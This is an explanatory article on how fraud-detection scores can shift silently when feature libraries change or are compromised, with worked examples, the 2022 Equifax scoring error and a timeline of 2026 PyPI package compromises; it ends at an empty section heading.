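# Fraud scores silently altered by a compromised feature library, and how to trace the fault to a version

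## How a fraud score is computed and where outside code enters

A fraud detection system is software that estimates how likely each payment is to be fraudulent. Banks, card issuers and online shops use these systems because nobody could inspect millions of payments a day by hand. A statistical model computes a single score from numbers and categories called features, such as the amount, the distance from the cardholder's home and the card's payments in the last hour. Programs compute most features from raw data, and much of their code comes from feature libraries, which people outside the company often write and maintain.

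If a library starts to compute a feature differently, because its maintainers made a mistake or someone tampered with it, the model receives different inputs and returns different scores. This can happen without any program crashing. If the change affects only one kind of payment, the system can still catch nearly as much fraud overall as before. Tracing such a fault to one version of one library requires some knowledge of how a score is computed.

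### From payment to decision

Most of the raw record of a card payment is of little use to a fraud model. *Baseline feature transformation*, part of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, starts from about 1.75 million simulated payments, each with an identifier, a date and time, an amount, a customer number, a merchant number and a fraud label. The size of an identifier means nothing, even though customer number 4961 is larger than 596, so code has to replace identifiers with counts, averages and yes-or-no values that are meaningful as numbers.

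One customer in the simulated data paid at 07:19, 18:00 and 19:02 on 1 April 2018, and again at 08:51 the next morning. For that last payment, the feature "payments in the past day" is 3, because the 07:19 payment is outside the 24-hour window and the count includes the current payment. The handbook computes this with the rolling function of pandas, a widely used Python library for tables of data. The count depends on the timestamps, so if the code misread 08:51 as 18:51, the 18:00 payment would drop out too and the count would fall to 2.

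Real systems use many more features. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes an unnamed European retail bank whose model uses 87. Some describe the payment itself, such as its currency and the merchant's line of business. Others cover location, the device and how the customer proved their identity. Another group tracks the card's number of payments and spending over one hour, 24 hours and seven days. The bank scores about 4.2 million payments a day, of which roughly 0.08% turn out to be fraudulent. It allows 200 milliseconds for the whole computation.

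The score is usually a number between 0 and 1. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) define it as the estimated probability that a payment with the given features is fraudulent, in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, which uses data from the payment company Worldline. The issuer flags payments that score above a threshold. At the bank that Mestre and colleagues describe, software blocks some flagged payments immediately and sends others to an analyst, depending on the payment's value and the model's confidence. A system's detection rate, or recall, is the share of all fraudulent payments that it flags. The bank's model had a recall of 0.83 on evaluation data held back from training, but its recall in live traffic may differ.

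A fraud score is rarely the only input to a decision. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) describe how an anti-fraud department works, drawing on their experience at Booking.com. In their account, a decision system combines the model's output with rules that human investigators write, and it can also ask the user for further verification. A changed score therefore does not always change the decision, because the score may stay on the same side of the threshold or a rule may catch the payment anyway.

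Designs also differ in when the model runs. In the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system*, simple blocking rules run before the issuer authorises a payment, and the model scores it shortly afterwards. A high score can lead to a blocked card and prevent the next fraud, so a wrongly low score leaves the card open to further fraud. The bank with the 200-millisecond limit can stop the payment itself, so a wrongly low score there lets a fraudulent payment through.

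### What a fraud label is

The score is an estimate of whether a payment is fraudulent. People later have to produce the label, which records whether it actually was.

Investigators supply some labels by calling the cardholder about a flagged payment and recording it as genuine or fraudulent. This takes time, so they can check only a small number of payments. In the Worldline case that Carcillo and colleagues studied, the system raised 100 alerts a day. Customers supply other labels when they report a payment on their statement that they did not make. The report may lead to a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank reverses the payment through the card network. A merchant may learn of the fraud only from a card issuer's notice, one of the sources that Tax and colleagues list. Unless the cardholder spots the payment at once, the label arrives days or weeks later (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues,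 2024, *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*).

Labels are also incomplete, and the gaps are not random. A payment that nobody questions is recorded as genuine. Automatic blocking hides labels too, since the cardholder has no reason to dispute a payment that never went through. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) simulated money laundering with a program that generated the criminal payments, so their true number was known. Only 14.5% of them received a confirmed label, which required an older set of rules to flag the payment and an investigator to agree. Labels for card fraud should be more complete, because money laundering often has no cardholder to complain, but they also undercount fraud. When a system stops flagging some kind of fraud, it also stops sending those payments to investigators and so loses one of its sources of labels for them.

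### Why training and scoring need the same feature code

During training, software computes features for many past payments, attaches the labels, and fits the model to them. During scoring, software computes the same features for one new payment within milliseconds, and the trained model returns a score. Because the two jobs look so different, companies have often written separate code for them, with a slow program that reads months of history for training and a fast one that keeps running totals for scoring.

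The model has learned from one particular way of counting. Suppose that, in the training data, fraud becomes common once a card has made more than six payments in a day. If the training code included the current payment but the live code leaves it out, the model receives a count of six when the card makes its seventh payment. The model hasn't changed, but the count no longer means what it did in training. Engineers call this mismatch training-serving skew.

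Stripe's *Shepherd*, written by an engineer at the payment company, describes the usual remedy, in which developers define each feature once and a shared platform computes it for both training and live use. Stripe adapted Chronon, which Airbnb had developed, and used it to build a fraud model with over 200 features for euro bank payments. Ten companies took part in a meeting on Chronon that Airbnb hosted in March 2025, and attendees named inconsistencies between live and stored features among their shared problems.

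A feature that is defined only once can still go wrong when software translates it into working code. Abolfadl defined 29 features once each and had them compiled into three programs, one each for historical data, data streams and live scoring. Automatic tests compared the historical and live results and checked that replacing later payments never changed an earlier feature value. The tests found three errors that human reviewers had not noticed when reading the code. One counted one earlier payment, instead of none, for every account's first payment. Another confused the payments an account had sent with those it had received, and the third included payments from the same millisecond as the one being scored.

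When training and scoring share feature code, they have to use the same version of it, down to the file. A model may go into service in March and still be scoring payments in September. If someone upgrades the shared library in June, the feature's definition is still the same on paper, but the model was trained on numbers from the old version and now receives numbers from the new one.

### Packages, artifacts and lockfiles

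Outside code reaches a company as packages, which are bundles of code that their authors publish under a name, usually in a public registry such as the Python Package Index. Each release has a version number. By a widespread convention, a change in the last part of the number (2.4.0 to 2.4.8, for example) means the release makes repairs that should not require users to change anything.

The file that a computer installs is called an artifact. One version can have several artifacts, such as one for Linux and another for Windows. A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, identifies an artifact exactly because in practice two different files never share one. A version number is weaker evidence of which file was installed, because it is a name the publisher gave to the release.

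When a fraud team installs a feature library, the installer also fetches the packages that library needs, called its dependencies, and the packages those need in turn, called transitive dependencies. The team may never have heard of a transitive dependency, yet it can still affect a feature. In May 2026 the pandas developers fixed a fault in the handling of dates with time zones (*What's new in 3.0.3*, 2026). The fault appeared only alongside an older version of pytz, a separate time-zone package, so one company could have had it while another running the same version of pandas did not.

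Teams often specify a range of acceptable versions for a library, such as 2.4 up to but not including 3. The installer then picks a version in that range, normally the newest available when it runs. A lockfile fixes the choice by listing the exact version of every package, including transitive dependencies, and in many formats the hash of every artifact. Two builds from the same lockfile on the same kind of machine therefore install the same code, but the lockfile does not show whether that code is correct. Teams also have to update the lockfile from time to time, if only to get security fixes, and many let an automated tool propose the new versions in bulk.

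A routine rebuild can change a feature that nobody on the fraud team has edited. Suppose an engineer rebuilds the scoring service to get a newer version of Python or a fix to the web server. The updated lockfile brings in a dozen other upgrades, the tests pass, and the service starts. A colleague who reviews the change sees a list of version numbers. The model file, the threshold and the team's own code are unchanged, but the environment, meaning the full set of artifacts, settings and reference data used to run scoring, is different. A compromise, meaning an unauthorised change to a package that reaches its users, can enter the same way.

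### Where outside code touches the features

Date handling is probably the most exposed point, because many fraud features count events over a period of time. In January 2026 pandas changed the precision with which it stores many dates from billionths of a second to millionths. According to pandas' *What's new in 3.0.0* (2026), most users should notice nothing, but programs that convert dates to whole numbers will now get results 1,000 times smaller. If the code for a feature such as "seconds since the card's last payment" subtracts two of these whole numbers and divides by a billion, a one-hour gap becomes 3.6 seconds instead of 3,600. To a fraud model, that looks like automated use of the card.

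Version 3.0.0 was a major release with prominent warnings, so a careful team could prepare for it. Small releases attract less attention but can also change results. pandas' *What's new in 3.0.2* (2026) lists a fix to a date filter that had "silently returned empty results" for dates with the coarser precision. The May release fixed a duration function that had ignored the unit of whole numbers, but only when the same list also held fractional ones. All of these were honest mistakes or deliberate improvements, and they show that a fault can depend on an input detail few people would think to test.

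Contact details need cleaning before a system can compare them. A customer may type the same phone number with or without a country code, so a library converts both versions to a standard form, and the system then counts how many accounts share the number. If a new version of the library treats one country's prefixes differently, numbers that used to match no longer do, and the count drops only for customers in that country. Street addresses have the same problem because people write them with different abbreviations, accents and ordering.

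For online payments, a library may also read the text that identifies a browser and its operating system, and convert it into a device category. An unfamiliar browser may be categorized as "other". Location lookup converts an internet address into a country or city using a table that a supplier updates. The table is data rather than code, but a new edition can change the country assigned to a customer, just as a new version of a program can.

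These errors accumulate in aggregation, the counting and summing itself, which also has errors of its own. The pandas code change *BUG* (2023), listed for version 2.1.2, repaired the rolling function, which the handbook uses to count a customer's recent payments. The function had returned incorrect values for dates stored in any unit other than billionths of a second. Version 3.0.0 also changed grouped totals. Under one setting, the sum for a combination of two categories with no entries used to be "missing" and is now zero. Either result is defensible in a table of spending by country and type of shop, but a model that learned from "missing" may treat zero quite differently.

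Outside code can change a fraud score even after the features have been computed. Abolfadl converted a trained model to ONNX, a portable file format for models, and scored 303,129 simulated payments with the original and the converted model. The average score moved by less than one ten-millionth, but alerts rose 12%, from 6,458 to 7,232, because the converted model added up its numbers with less precision. The alert threshold in that test was extremely low, about 0.0004, which made the alert count unusually sensitive to rounding. With a higher threshold, the count might not have changed.

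### An invented example

This example uses an invented card issuer, with invented figures of a realistic size. The issuer scores 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 2,000 (0.2%) are fraudulent. Carcillo and colleagues report about the same share for their card data. The system flags 80% of the fraudulent payments.

One of the model's features is the number of payments a card has made recently. A high count is a useful warning sign. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Real-world data* fitted a very simple model to real card payments and found that the main fraud pattern combined a recently compromised terminal with a large number of payments by the customer in the previous 24 hours. The invented issuer computes its count with an outside feature library, L.

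A routine rebuild of the scoring service upgrades 16 packages, including L, which goes from version 2.4.0 to 2.4.8. The new version counts correctly for almost every payment, but when a timestamp has an unusual time-zone offset, such as Nepal's UTC+5:45, it leaves out some of the card's recent payments. The count is then too low, so a card that a thief is using repeatedly in quick succession looks like a card in ordinary use.

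Payments with such an offset form a slice, meaning a part of the traffic that shares some attribute. This slice holds 5,000 payments a day, 40 of them fraudulent. The system flagged 32 of those 40 before the rebuild and flags only 8 after it. The thieves have not changed their methods, nobody has changed the model or the threshold, and the scoring service reports no errors.

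## What a silent score shift is, and what it is not

After the rebuild in the invented example, the issuer's system flags 24 fewer fraudulent payments a day in one small slice of payments. Many things could cause such a drop, and most don't involve a library. To isolate the library's effect, the issuer can take a payment exactly as recorded at the time and score it twice with the same model, once using version 2.4.0 of L and once using 2.4.8. The score shift is the difference between the two scores.

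### The shift and the affected set

Let x stand for the raw input for one payment. It includes the payment's own record, the card's earlier payments, and the time of scoring, because "payments in the past hour" means nothing without a time. Let g be the feature code, which turns x into features, and f the model, which turns features into a score. If g_old is the feature code before an upgrade and g_new the code after it, the score shift for that payment is

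f(g_new(x)) − f(g_old(x))

The model and the raw input are the same in both terms, so any difference must come from the feature code. A negative shift means the new score is lower.

In practice, g covers everything in the environment that helps produce the features, including settings and reference data such as the table that maps internet addresses to countries. A package that runs the model can also change, as in Abolfadl's ONNX test. The arithmetic inside f then differs slightly too, so engineers have to compare the two complete environments.

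The affected set contains the inputs whose shift is not zero. In the invented example it makes up at most 0.5% of traffic, because only 5,000 of the million daily payments have an unusual time-zone offset. The true share is probably lower, because a card with no other recent payment has a count of one both before and after the upgrade. If 2,000 of the 5,000 payments come from cards whose count falls, and every such fall changes the score, the affected set is 2,000 payments a day, or 0.2% of traffic.

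Decisions change less often than scores. In this slice, the upgrade changed the decision for 24 of the 40 fraudulent payments, and some of the other 16 may have a lower score but the same decision.

Taken literally, "not zero" would include differences in the tenth decimal place that come only from rounding. Engineers can ignore shifts below a tolerance such as one millionth, but they should count changed decisions separately, because rounding alone can change the number of alerts when the threshold is as low as the one in Abolfadl's test.

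### One score worked by hand

A model with a single feature is enough to show the arithmetic. It computes

log-odds = −4 + 0.9 × recent payments

The odds of fraud are the probability that a payment is fraudulent divided by the probability that it is genuine, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A card with five recent payments has log-odds of −4 + 4.5 = 0.5. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power 0.5 gives odds of 1.65 to 1, which is a probability of 1.65 / 2.65, or 0.62. The system flags the payment because this is above the threshold of 0.5.

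Suppose the new version of L counts only one of those five payments. The log-odds are −4 + 0.9 = −3.1, the odds are 0.045 to 1, and the score is 0.04. The shift is −0.58, and the system lets the payment through.

The size of the shift depends on where the card started:

| Actual recent payments | Payments counted | Correct score | New score | Shift | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.04 | −0.58 | flagged, now missed |
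| 5 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.22 | flagged, now missed |
| 9 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.02 | still flagged |
| 9 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.62 | −0.36 | still flagged |
| 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.06 | not flagged either way |

Leaving out one payment lowers the score by 0.22 for a card with five payments but by only 0.02 for a card with nine. Scores in this model change fastest near 0.5, which is also the threshold. The average error in a feature therefore does not reliably predict how many decisions will change.

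### Why decision trees jump or stay still

Many fraud models use decision trees instead of a smooth formula. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a fixed score. Suppose a tree first tests whether the card has made more than four recent payments. If it has not, the score is 0.05. If it has, the tree then tests whether the amount is above €200, and the score is 0.70 if it is and 0.35 if it is not.

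For a payment of €300, a count of five gives a score of 0.70 and a count of four gives 0.05, so leaving out one payment lowers the score by 0.65, about three times as much as in the formula above. If the count falls from nine to five, the score doesn't change, because both counts are above four.

Real models usually combine hundreds of trees with different cut-off points, which makes the jumps smaller. If a model averages 100 trees and 30 of them behave like the one above while the other 70 have no cut-off between four and five, the same error lowers the average by 30% of 0.65, or about 0.20. Some ranges can still contain no cut-off from any tree, and an error that moves the feature only within such a range does not change the score.

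The affected set therefore depends on the model as well as the library. If the model uses the count of recent payments only for foreign cards, an undercount doesn't change the scores of domestic cards. A replacement model with different cut-offs may have a different affected set, even if the library stays the same. Engineers should compare feature values as well as scores, because a score can stay the same when a feature behind it is wrong.

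### What makes a shift silent

A score shift is silent when no program raises an error and every value keeps a valid type and range. The undercounted card has a recent-payment count of one, which is a whole number and common among ordinary cards. If L had returned −3 or text, a basic validity check could have stopped the payment or raised an alarm. But a range check can establish only that a count of one is possible, so someone has to recount the card's payments to find out whether it is correct.

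Nearly all payments are genuine and most get low scores, so an altered score of 0.04 does not stand out.

A fault can also become silent on its way through the system. Suppose L fails on an unusual timestamp and returns "missing", and the issuer's own code replaces missing counts with zero to avoid delaying payments. The library signals a problem, but the model receives an ordinary zero. The replacement rule was probably sensible when someone wrote it, since occasional missing values are normal in payment data.

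Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Summoning Demons*, searched open-source machine learning software for exploitable faults and noted that such faults can change predictions without any other side effect. They found seven, most of them in programs for recognising images or analysing malicious software. Some caused crashes, which are easier to notice. Their work is evidence that feature-extraction code in widely used packages can go wrong, but it does not estimate how often this happens in fraud detection.

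### Other causes of the same symptom

Suppose the issuer knows only that it is catching less fraud in one slice. It rescores some of the fraudulent payments it missed, using the same model with each version of L. Whether the two versions give different scores depends on the cause.

Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the features and fraud. Thieves who used to make many quick payments may switch to a single large one, so a low count no longer indicates a safe card. The system misses more fraud, but both versions of L give the same score because both compute the count correctly. Retraining the model on recent payments corrects for drift, but it would not repair a faulty count.

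In evasion, a fraudster deliberately makes payments look ordinary to get a low score. The shift is again zero. The raw records help distinguish evasion from a faulty feature, because the evader's card really was used for only one recent payment, whereas the card in the worked example was used for five but had a feature value of one. Stevens and colleagues describe an intermediate case, where an attacker supplies an input that triggers a fault in the software. If both versions of the library contain that fault, they return the same wrong feature and the shift is zero. A zero shift therefore means only that the two versions agree on that input, so it is still worth comparing the feature with the raw record.

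Poisoned training data cause a model to learn a false pattern. Someone might add records or change labels, as researchers have done in experiments on models for tabular data. The features of a new payment are still correct, so swapping the library doesn't change the score. The engineer instead has to keep the features fixed and compare the model's score with that of a model trained on clean data.

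A change at a data supplier can look very much like a library fault. Suppose the processor that sends payment records to the issuer switches from Greenwich time to local time without announcing it. The raw input changes, but both versions of L count from the same misleading timestamps, so the shift is zero. The evidence is in the processor's records from before and after the switch. However, some suppliers provide data that belong to the environment, such as the location table. A new edition of that table can give an old payment a different score, which is a score shift even if the library's code is unchanged. Engineers then need to swap the table and the library separately to find out which caused the shift.

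If the training and scoring code do not match, the features may have been wrong since the model went into service. The two versions of L can agree with each other and still differ from the program that prepared the training data. Running that program on the same raw input exposes the mismatch. A faulty upgrade also makes scoring differ from training, but the older version of L still produces the feature value that the model learned from.

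A defective processor can also change a score, because it may occasionally get a calculation wrong without reporting an error. If an engineer repeats the computation with the same artifacts on a healthy machine, the score changes even though the library version has not. Intermittent errors are harder to catch, because the original machine may give the right answer the next time. An engineer can run both library versions several times on more than one machine to see whether the difference depends on the version or the machine.

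Several of these causes can be present at once. If thieves notice that payments from one region keep getting through, they may send more of them. Fraud in that slice then rises because of both the faulty library and the change in behaviour. The shift on each payment still measures the library's effect. A feature that L undercounts lowers the score by the same amount whether the slice contains 40 fraudulent payments a day or 400.

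The calculation cannot establish intent, because a maintainer's mistake and a compromise can change the same line of code in the same way and produce identical scores. Evidence of a compromise has to come from elsewhere, such as the package's source code, build and release history.

### When the new score is the right one

Suppose the maintainers of L discover the counting error and correct it in version 2.4.9. The score for the card with five payments goes from 0.04 back to 0.62, a shift of +0.58. Nothing crashes and all the values are valid, so by the definition the repair is also a silent score shift, of the same size as the fault's, in the opposite direction.

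A score shift measures how much a score changed, not which score is correct. Deciding that requires knowing what the feature is meant to count. In this example, the raw record contains five payments, so a count of five is right and a count of one is wrong. The direction of the shift would not have shown which score was correct, since a faulty library can raise scores and a good repair can lower them.

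Some features have no obviously correct value. One example is the total for an empty combination of categories, which changed in pandas 3.0.0. A fraud team is better off keeping the convention the model was trained on, at least until the team retrains it. An upgrade can therefore improve the library and still make a particular model's scores worse.

The definition also does not specify who made the change. An authorised release can contain a serious mistake, and a tampered release can compute every feature correctly while doing other damage, such as stealing passwords. Investigators therefore must determine separately whether the score changed, whether the new value is wrong, and whether the package's maintainers approved the code.

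### When the model has learned from the fault

Fraud teams retrain their models regularly. If they retrain before anyone notices a faulty feature, the new model learns from wrong values, and reinstalling the old library no longer restores the old scores.

Suppose a library starts halving the count of recent payments for every card. In the one-feature model, a card with four recent payments should get a score of 0.40, just below the threshold. With the halved count of two, it gets 0.10. The issuer then retrains the model on halved counts, and the weight on the feature doubles from 0.9 to 1.8. The card's log-odds are now −4 + 1.8 × 2 = −0.4, and its score is 0.40 again.

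The scores now look normal, although the feature is still wrong. When somebody repairs the library, the count returns to four, the log-odds become −4 + 1.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the score jumps to 0.96. The system starts to flag every card with four recent payments, including many that belong to honest customers. Engineers may conclude that the repair is faulty and reverse it.

Retraining cannot compensate in this way for the fault in L, because L undercounts only some payments, and by different amounts for different cards. Suppose 3,000 genuine and 30 fraudulent payments in the slice all have a count of one. Some of the fraudulent ones should have had a count of five or six, but because the model receives the same count for all of them, no weight on the count can separate them. The slice is also so small that it hardly affects the weight the model learns from the other 995,000 payments a day. A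 larger model might learn that payments from the slice are generally riskier, but it would then also raise the scores of ordinary customers there.

This gets worse when the system misses a fraudulent payment and nobody reports it, because the new model is then trained on both a wrong count and a wrong label for that payment.

The definition still works after retraining, provided that the engineer states which model f is. To measure the effect of the original upgrade, the engineer has to run both computations with the model that was in service at the time. Running them with the retrained model instead shows what would happen if the issuer replaced the library today. A safe repair usually means restoring both the old model and the old library, or recomputing the training features with corrected code and retraining.

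### The Equifax error of 2022

The best documented real case of this kind is an accident at Equifax, one of the three major US credit bureaus. These companies sell lenders people's borrowing records and scores that estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. The error affected credit scores rather than fraud scores, and it came from a mistake in Equifax's own code rather than an attack on an outside library. But a code change altered the features given to an unchanged model, and Equifax sold the resulting scores for three weeks.

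The most detailed official account of the Equifax error is the *Consent Order* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on its Online Model Server (OMS). Certain features that depended on dates, such as whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, then used a fixed date instead of the current one. Scoring models, including FICO's, received these wrong features and returned wrong scores. Equifax also sold some of the features directly, so lenders that used them in their own models could get wrong scores too. The CFPB's shorter summary, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025), describes the cause as "test code" in a live scoring system.

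In National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022), an industry source gave two more examples of affected features: the number of credit inquiries within one month and the age of the person's oldest account. A fixed date could affect both, because "the past month" would always be the same month and an account would stop getting older. The results would still be ordinary counts and ages, so they would pass a range check.

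According to the CFPB's order, Equifax's analysis found that over 600,000 consumers received scores at least 10 points too low, and that 139,000 of them lost 25 points or more. Elsewhere the order puts the second figure at "more than 100,000". The bureau concluded that thousands of people may have been offered worse credit terms. Equifax consented to the order without admitting or denying these findings. It paid a $15 million penalty, which also covered failures in handling consumers' disputes about their records.

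In a statement on 2 August 2022, Equifax (2022) said that fewer than 300,000 consumers' scores had shifted by 25 points or more, and that most scores had not shifted at all. These figures differ from the CFPB's but are compatible with them. "Fewer than 300,000" is only an upper limit, and the company did not specify whether the scores had gone up or down, while the bureau counted only decreases.

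Most of the changes were small. The source quoted by National Mortgage Professional relayed figures for mortgage scores that Equifax had given to resellers. About 88% of the scores did not change, just under 9% moved by 10 points or less, under 3% by 11 to 20 points, and under 1% by more than 20. The affected share also varied between lenders. A letter from three members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2022), cites a Wall Street Journal report that one big bank received incorrect scores for 18% of its applicants, with an average change of 8 points.

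Equifax identified who was affected roughly as the definition requires, by comparing the scores and features its faulty code produced with simulated values corrected for the error. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), which would end a lawsuit over the error, describes this 2022 work as the "OMS Analysis". The settlement covers people in the United States for whom Equifax reported a score or feature that differed from what it would have been without the error. This is close to an affected set, but it counts people instead of individual scores, and it includes people whose features changed even if their score did not. The group has about four million members, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). The CFPB's count of people whose scores were at least 10 points too low is roughly 15% of that total.

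The settlement is worth $100 million, and Equifax denies liability. A court gave preliminary approval on 17 August 2026 and will consider final approval on 22 January 2027, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax credit score settlement claims are due Dec. 28* (2026).

Even the end date of the error was unclear at first. Equifax's August 2022 statement dated the fix to 6 April. The CFPB found that the error lasted until 8 April, and Equifax also gave that date in a statement quoted in AJC's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). The trade report from May 2022 contains both dates, with affected scores up to 6 April and a correction "by April 8". The company may have installed the fix on 6 April and finished the correction two days later, but none of these accounts confirms this. An investigator who stopped at 6 April could have missed two days of affected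 scores.

Lenders learned of the error about six weeks after the fix. SharperLending's *Equifax OMS Issue Remediated* (2022), a notice to the company's users, reported that about 12% of files were affected and that Equifax was expected to finish analysing the mortgage transactions by the week of 23 May. On 27 May National Mortgage Professional reported that Equifax had first notified lenders about a week earlier. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large buyers of US mortgages, had also only recently heard about it. By then some lenders had closed loans using the wrong scores.

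Equifax issued its public statement on 2 August, 118 days after 6 April. Two days later, Equifax (2022) explained that it had been sending lenders corrected scores for the affected period, and corrected data to those that had used its features to compute their own scores. In their letter of the same day, the members of Congress asked how the company had discovered the error. The CFPB did not explain how in its account of the incident, published more than two years later.

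## What a library compromise is, and what is known to have happened

Equifax's own engineers caused its error by accident. In a compromise, someone makes an unauthorised change to a package's code, build or release, and the change reaches the people who install the package. Stealing a developer's password without publishing anything is a security incident, but it cannot change anyone's fraud scores.

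An attacker may edit a library's source code, interfere with the automated build that turns the source code into an artifact, or upload a different file at release. In the last two cases the public source code stays clean, so reading it won't reveal that the installed file is malicious.

### Bugs, look-alikes and hostile maintainers

An accidental bug can also do silent damage. LiteLLM, made by a company of the same name, is software that passes requests from a business's programs to language models from different suppliers. Between 4 and 10 July 2026, versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 stopped some customers' requests from reusing stored work from earlier ones. Among the customers who reported the problem, the rate of reuse fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. Every request still succeeded and returned a correct answer, so the only symptoms were the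 lower rate of reuse and the higher bill. This was not a compromise, because LiteLLM's own developers wrote and released the change.

A look-alike package is a new package whose name resembles a well-known one. People install it by mistake when they mistype the name, and the genuine package is unchanged. Most malware on the Python Package Index (PyPI) arrives in new packages, many of them look-alikes, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). This malware is hard to police because people create 700 to 800 new projects there every day. Checking names carefully can protect a fraud team from look-alikes, but not from a compromise, which affects people who asked for the right package.

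A hostile maintainer has permission to publish and abuses it. The best known example is XZ Utils, a set of compression tools. A contributor spent over two years gaining the project's trust and the right to make releases, then added a hidden backdoor in early 2024. Because such a release is technically authorised, investigators will find no stolen account and no unfamiliar person behind the upload.

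### LiteLLM in March

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security faults. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in the automated system that tests and packages their code. Someone had compromised Trivy, and PyPI traces the malicious LiteLLM releases to an access token that leaked as a result. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attacker appears to have bypassed the normal release process and uploaded files directly to PyPI. Anyone who installed LiteLLM from its source code on GitHub therefore got a clean copy.

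LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 appeared on 24 March. LiteLLM said in its notice that the files went up at 10:39 UTC and were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI says that they were available for 2 hours 32 minutes, that the first user report came after 1 hour 19 minutes, and that it blocked the files 1 hour 12 minutes later. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, because PyPI runs the registry and did the blocking. LiteLLM allowed a sensible margin by telling anyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check whether they were affected.

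Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. The usual rate for all versions of LiteLLM is about 1,700 downloads a minute. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetch the newest version, whatever it is. One company's automated builds can download the same package many times a day, so the downloads came from fewer than 119,000 companies.

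Some users may have received the malicious versions without choosing to install LiteLLM. The company warned in its notice that other packages could have brought it in as a transitive dependency.

### elementary-data in April

The package elementary-data monitors data and machine-learning systems for anomalies, so it is closer to the work of a fraud team. OSV's *MAL-2026-3083* (2026), an entry in a public database of faulty and malicious packages, reports that an attacker exploited a weakness in the project's automated workflows to publish a malicious version, 0.23.3. It was available on PyPI for 11 hours 25 minutes, from 22:20 UTC on 24 April to 09:45 the next morning. heise online's *Script Injection and Data Theft* gives the same times in Central European Summer Time. The developers then replaced the release with a clean version, 0.23.4.

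The OSV entry lists an automated analysis timestamped 22:54 UTC, 34 minutes after the upload. The database did not import that result until 27 April, so the timestamp is weak evidence of when anyone saw a warning. If the timestamp is accurate, the file remained available for nearly 11 hours after a scanner flagged the release.

### The Hades wave in June

In June, attackers published malicious versions of embiggen and ensmallen, two packages for machine learning on graphs, which are networks of linked items. Such packages turn a graph's structure into numbers that a model can use. Fraud teams use the same general technique to find groups of accounts that share phones or addresses. Of the packages in these incidents, embiggen and ensmallen are the closest to feature libraries, although biologists are their main users.

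OSV's *PYSEC-2026-231* (2026) and *PYSEC-2026-232* (2026) date these releases of embiggen and ensmallen, respectively, to 8 June 2026. StepSecurity, a company that monitors software supply chains, identifies the versions as embiggen 0.11.97 and ensmallen 0.8.101. The attackers published them with stolen credentials.

The releases belonged to a larger campaign that the security company Socket named Hades, after the references to Greek mythology in the places where the malware stored stolen data. SC Media reports that Socket first found 37 malicious files in 19 packages on a Sunday and announced 23 more package versions the next day. The campaign used both compromised packages and look-alikes such as "rsquests", which imitates the popular requests package. A team could have installed the same malware by mistyping a name or by installing a genuine package that had been compromised.

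The two OSV entries appeared on 24 and 25 June, more than two weeks after the releases. A company that relied only on those entries would have had no warning until then, even though security companies had already published warnings.

### LiteLLM again in October

LiteLLM tightened its release process after the March attack. *LiteLLM*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, describes signed releases and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. But on 21 October 2026, the company's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

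The attacker had obtained access tokens for three engineers' GitHub accounts. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes how the attacker used one account to change the release process and start the release, another to approve it, and the third to delete records of what had happened. The build used source code from a copy of the project with an almost identical name. The official source code for version 1.107.0 was clean, and the artifact had a valid signature but was not built from that code. What such a signature can prove depends on what it records about the build.

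The malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Ready-made Docker images, which bundle the software with everything it needs to run, were available from 11:46 to 14:20. An investigator who used only the PyPI times would miss almost an hour in which users could still have installed the malicious version.

### Microsoft's agent-framework in November

The agent-framework package is Microsoft's toolkit for building software agents on language models. On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* confirms that both came from the genuine publisher account associated with Microsoft. The attacker released the second after PyPI had blocked the first, so the block did not end the attacker's access.

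Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, reported that the attackers pushed the two versions in roughly half an hour. Within an hour, PyPI no longer offered either version, according to *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*, from the Finnish electronics magazine ETN. Microsoft also closed the public source code repository, and at the end of November could not say when it would reopen. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) found no explanation in the reports published by then of how the attacker had gained the right to publish.

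| Package | Malicious versions | Release date (2026) | Time on PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 1.82.7, 1.82.8 | 24 March | 2 h 32 min (disputed) |
| elementary-data | 0.23.3 | 24 April | 11 h 25 min |
| embiggen | 0.11.97 | 8 June | – |
| ensmallen | 0.8.101 | 8 June | – |
| LiteLLM | 1.107.0 | 21 October | 1 h 44 min |
| agent-framework | 1.26.1, 1.26.2 | 17 November | under an hour |

### What the malicious code did

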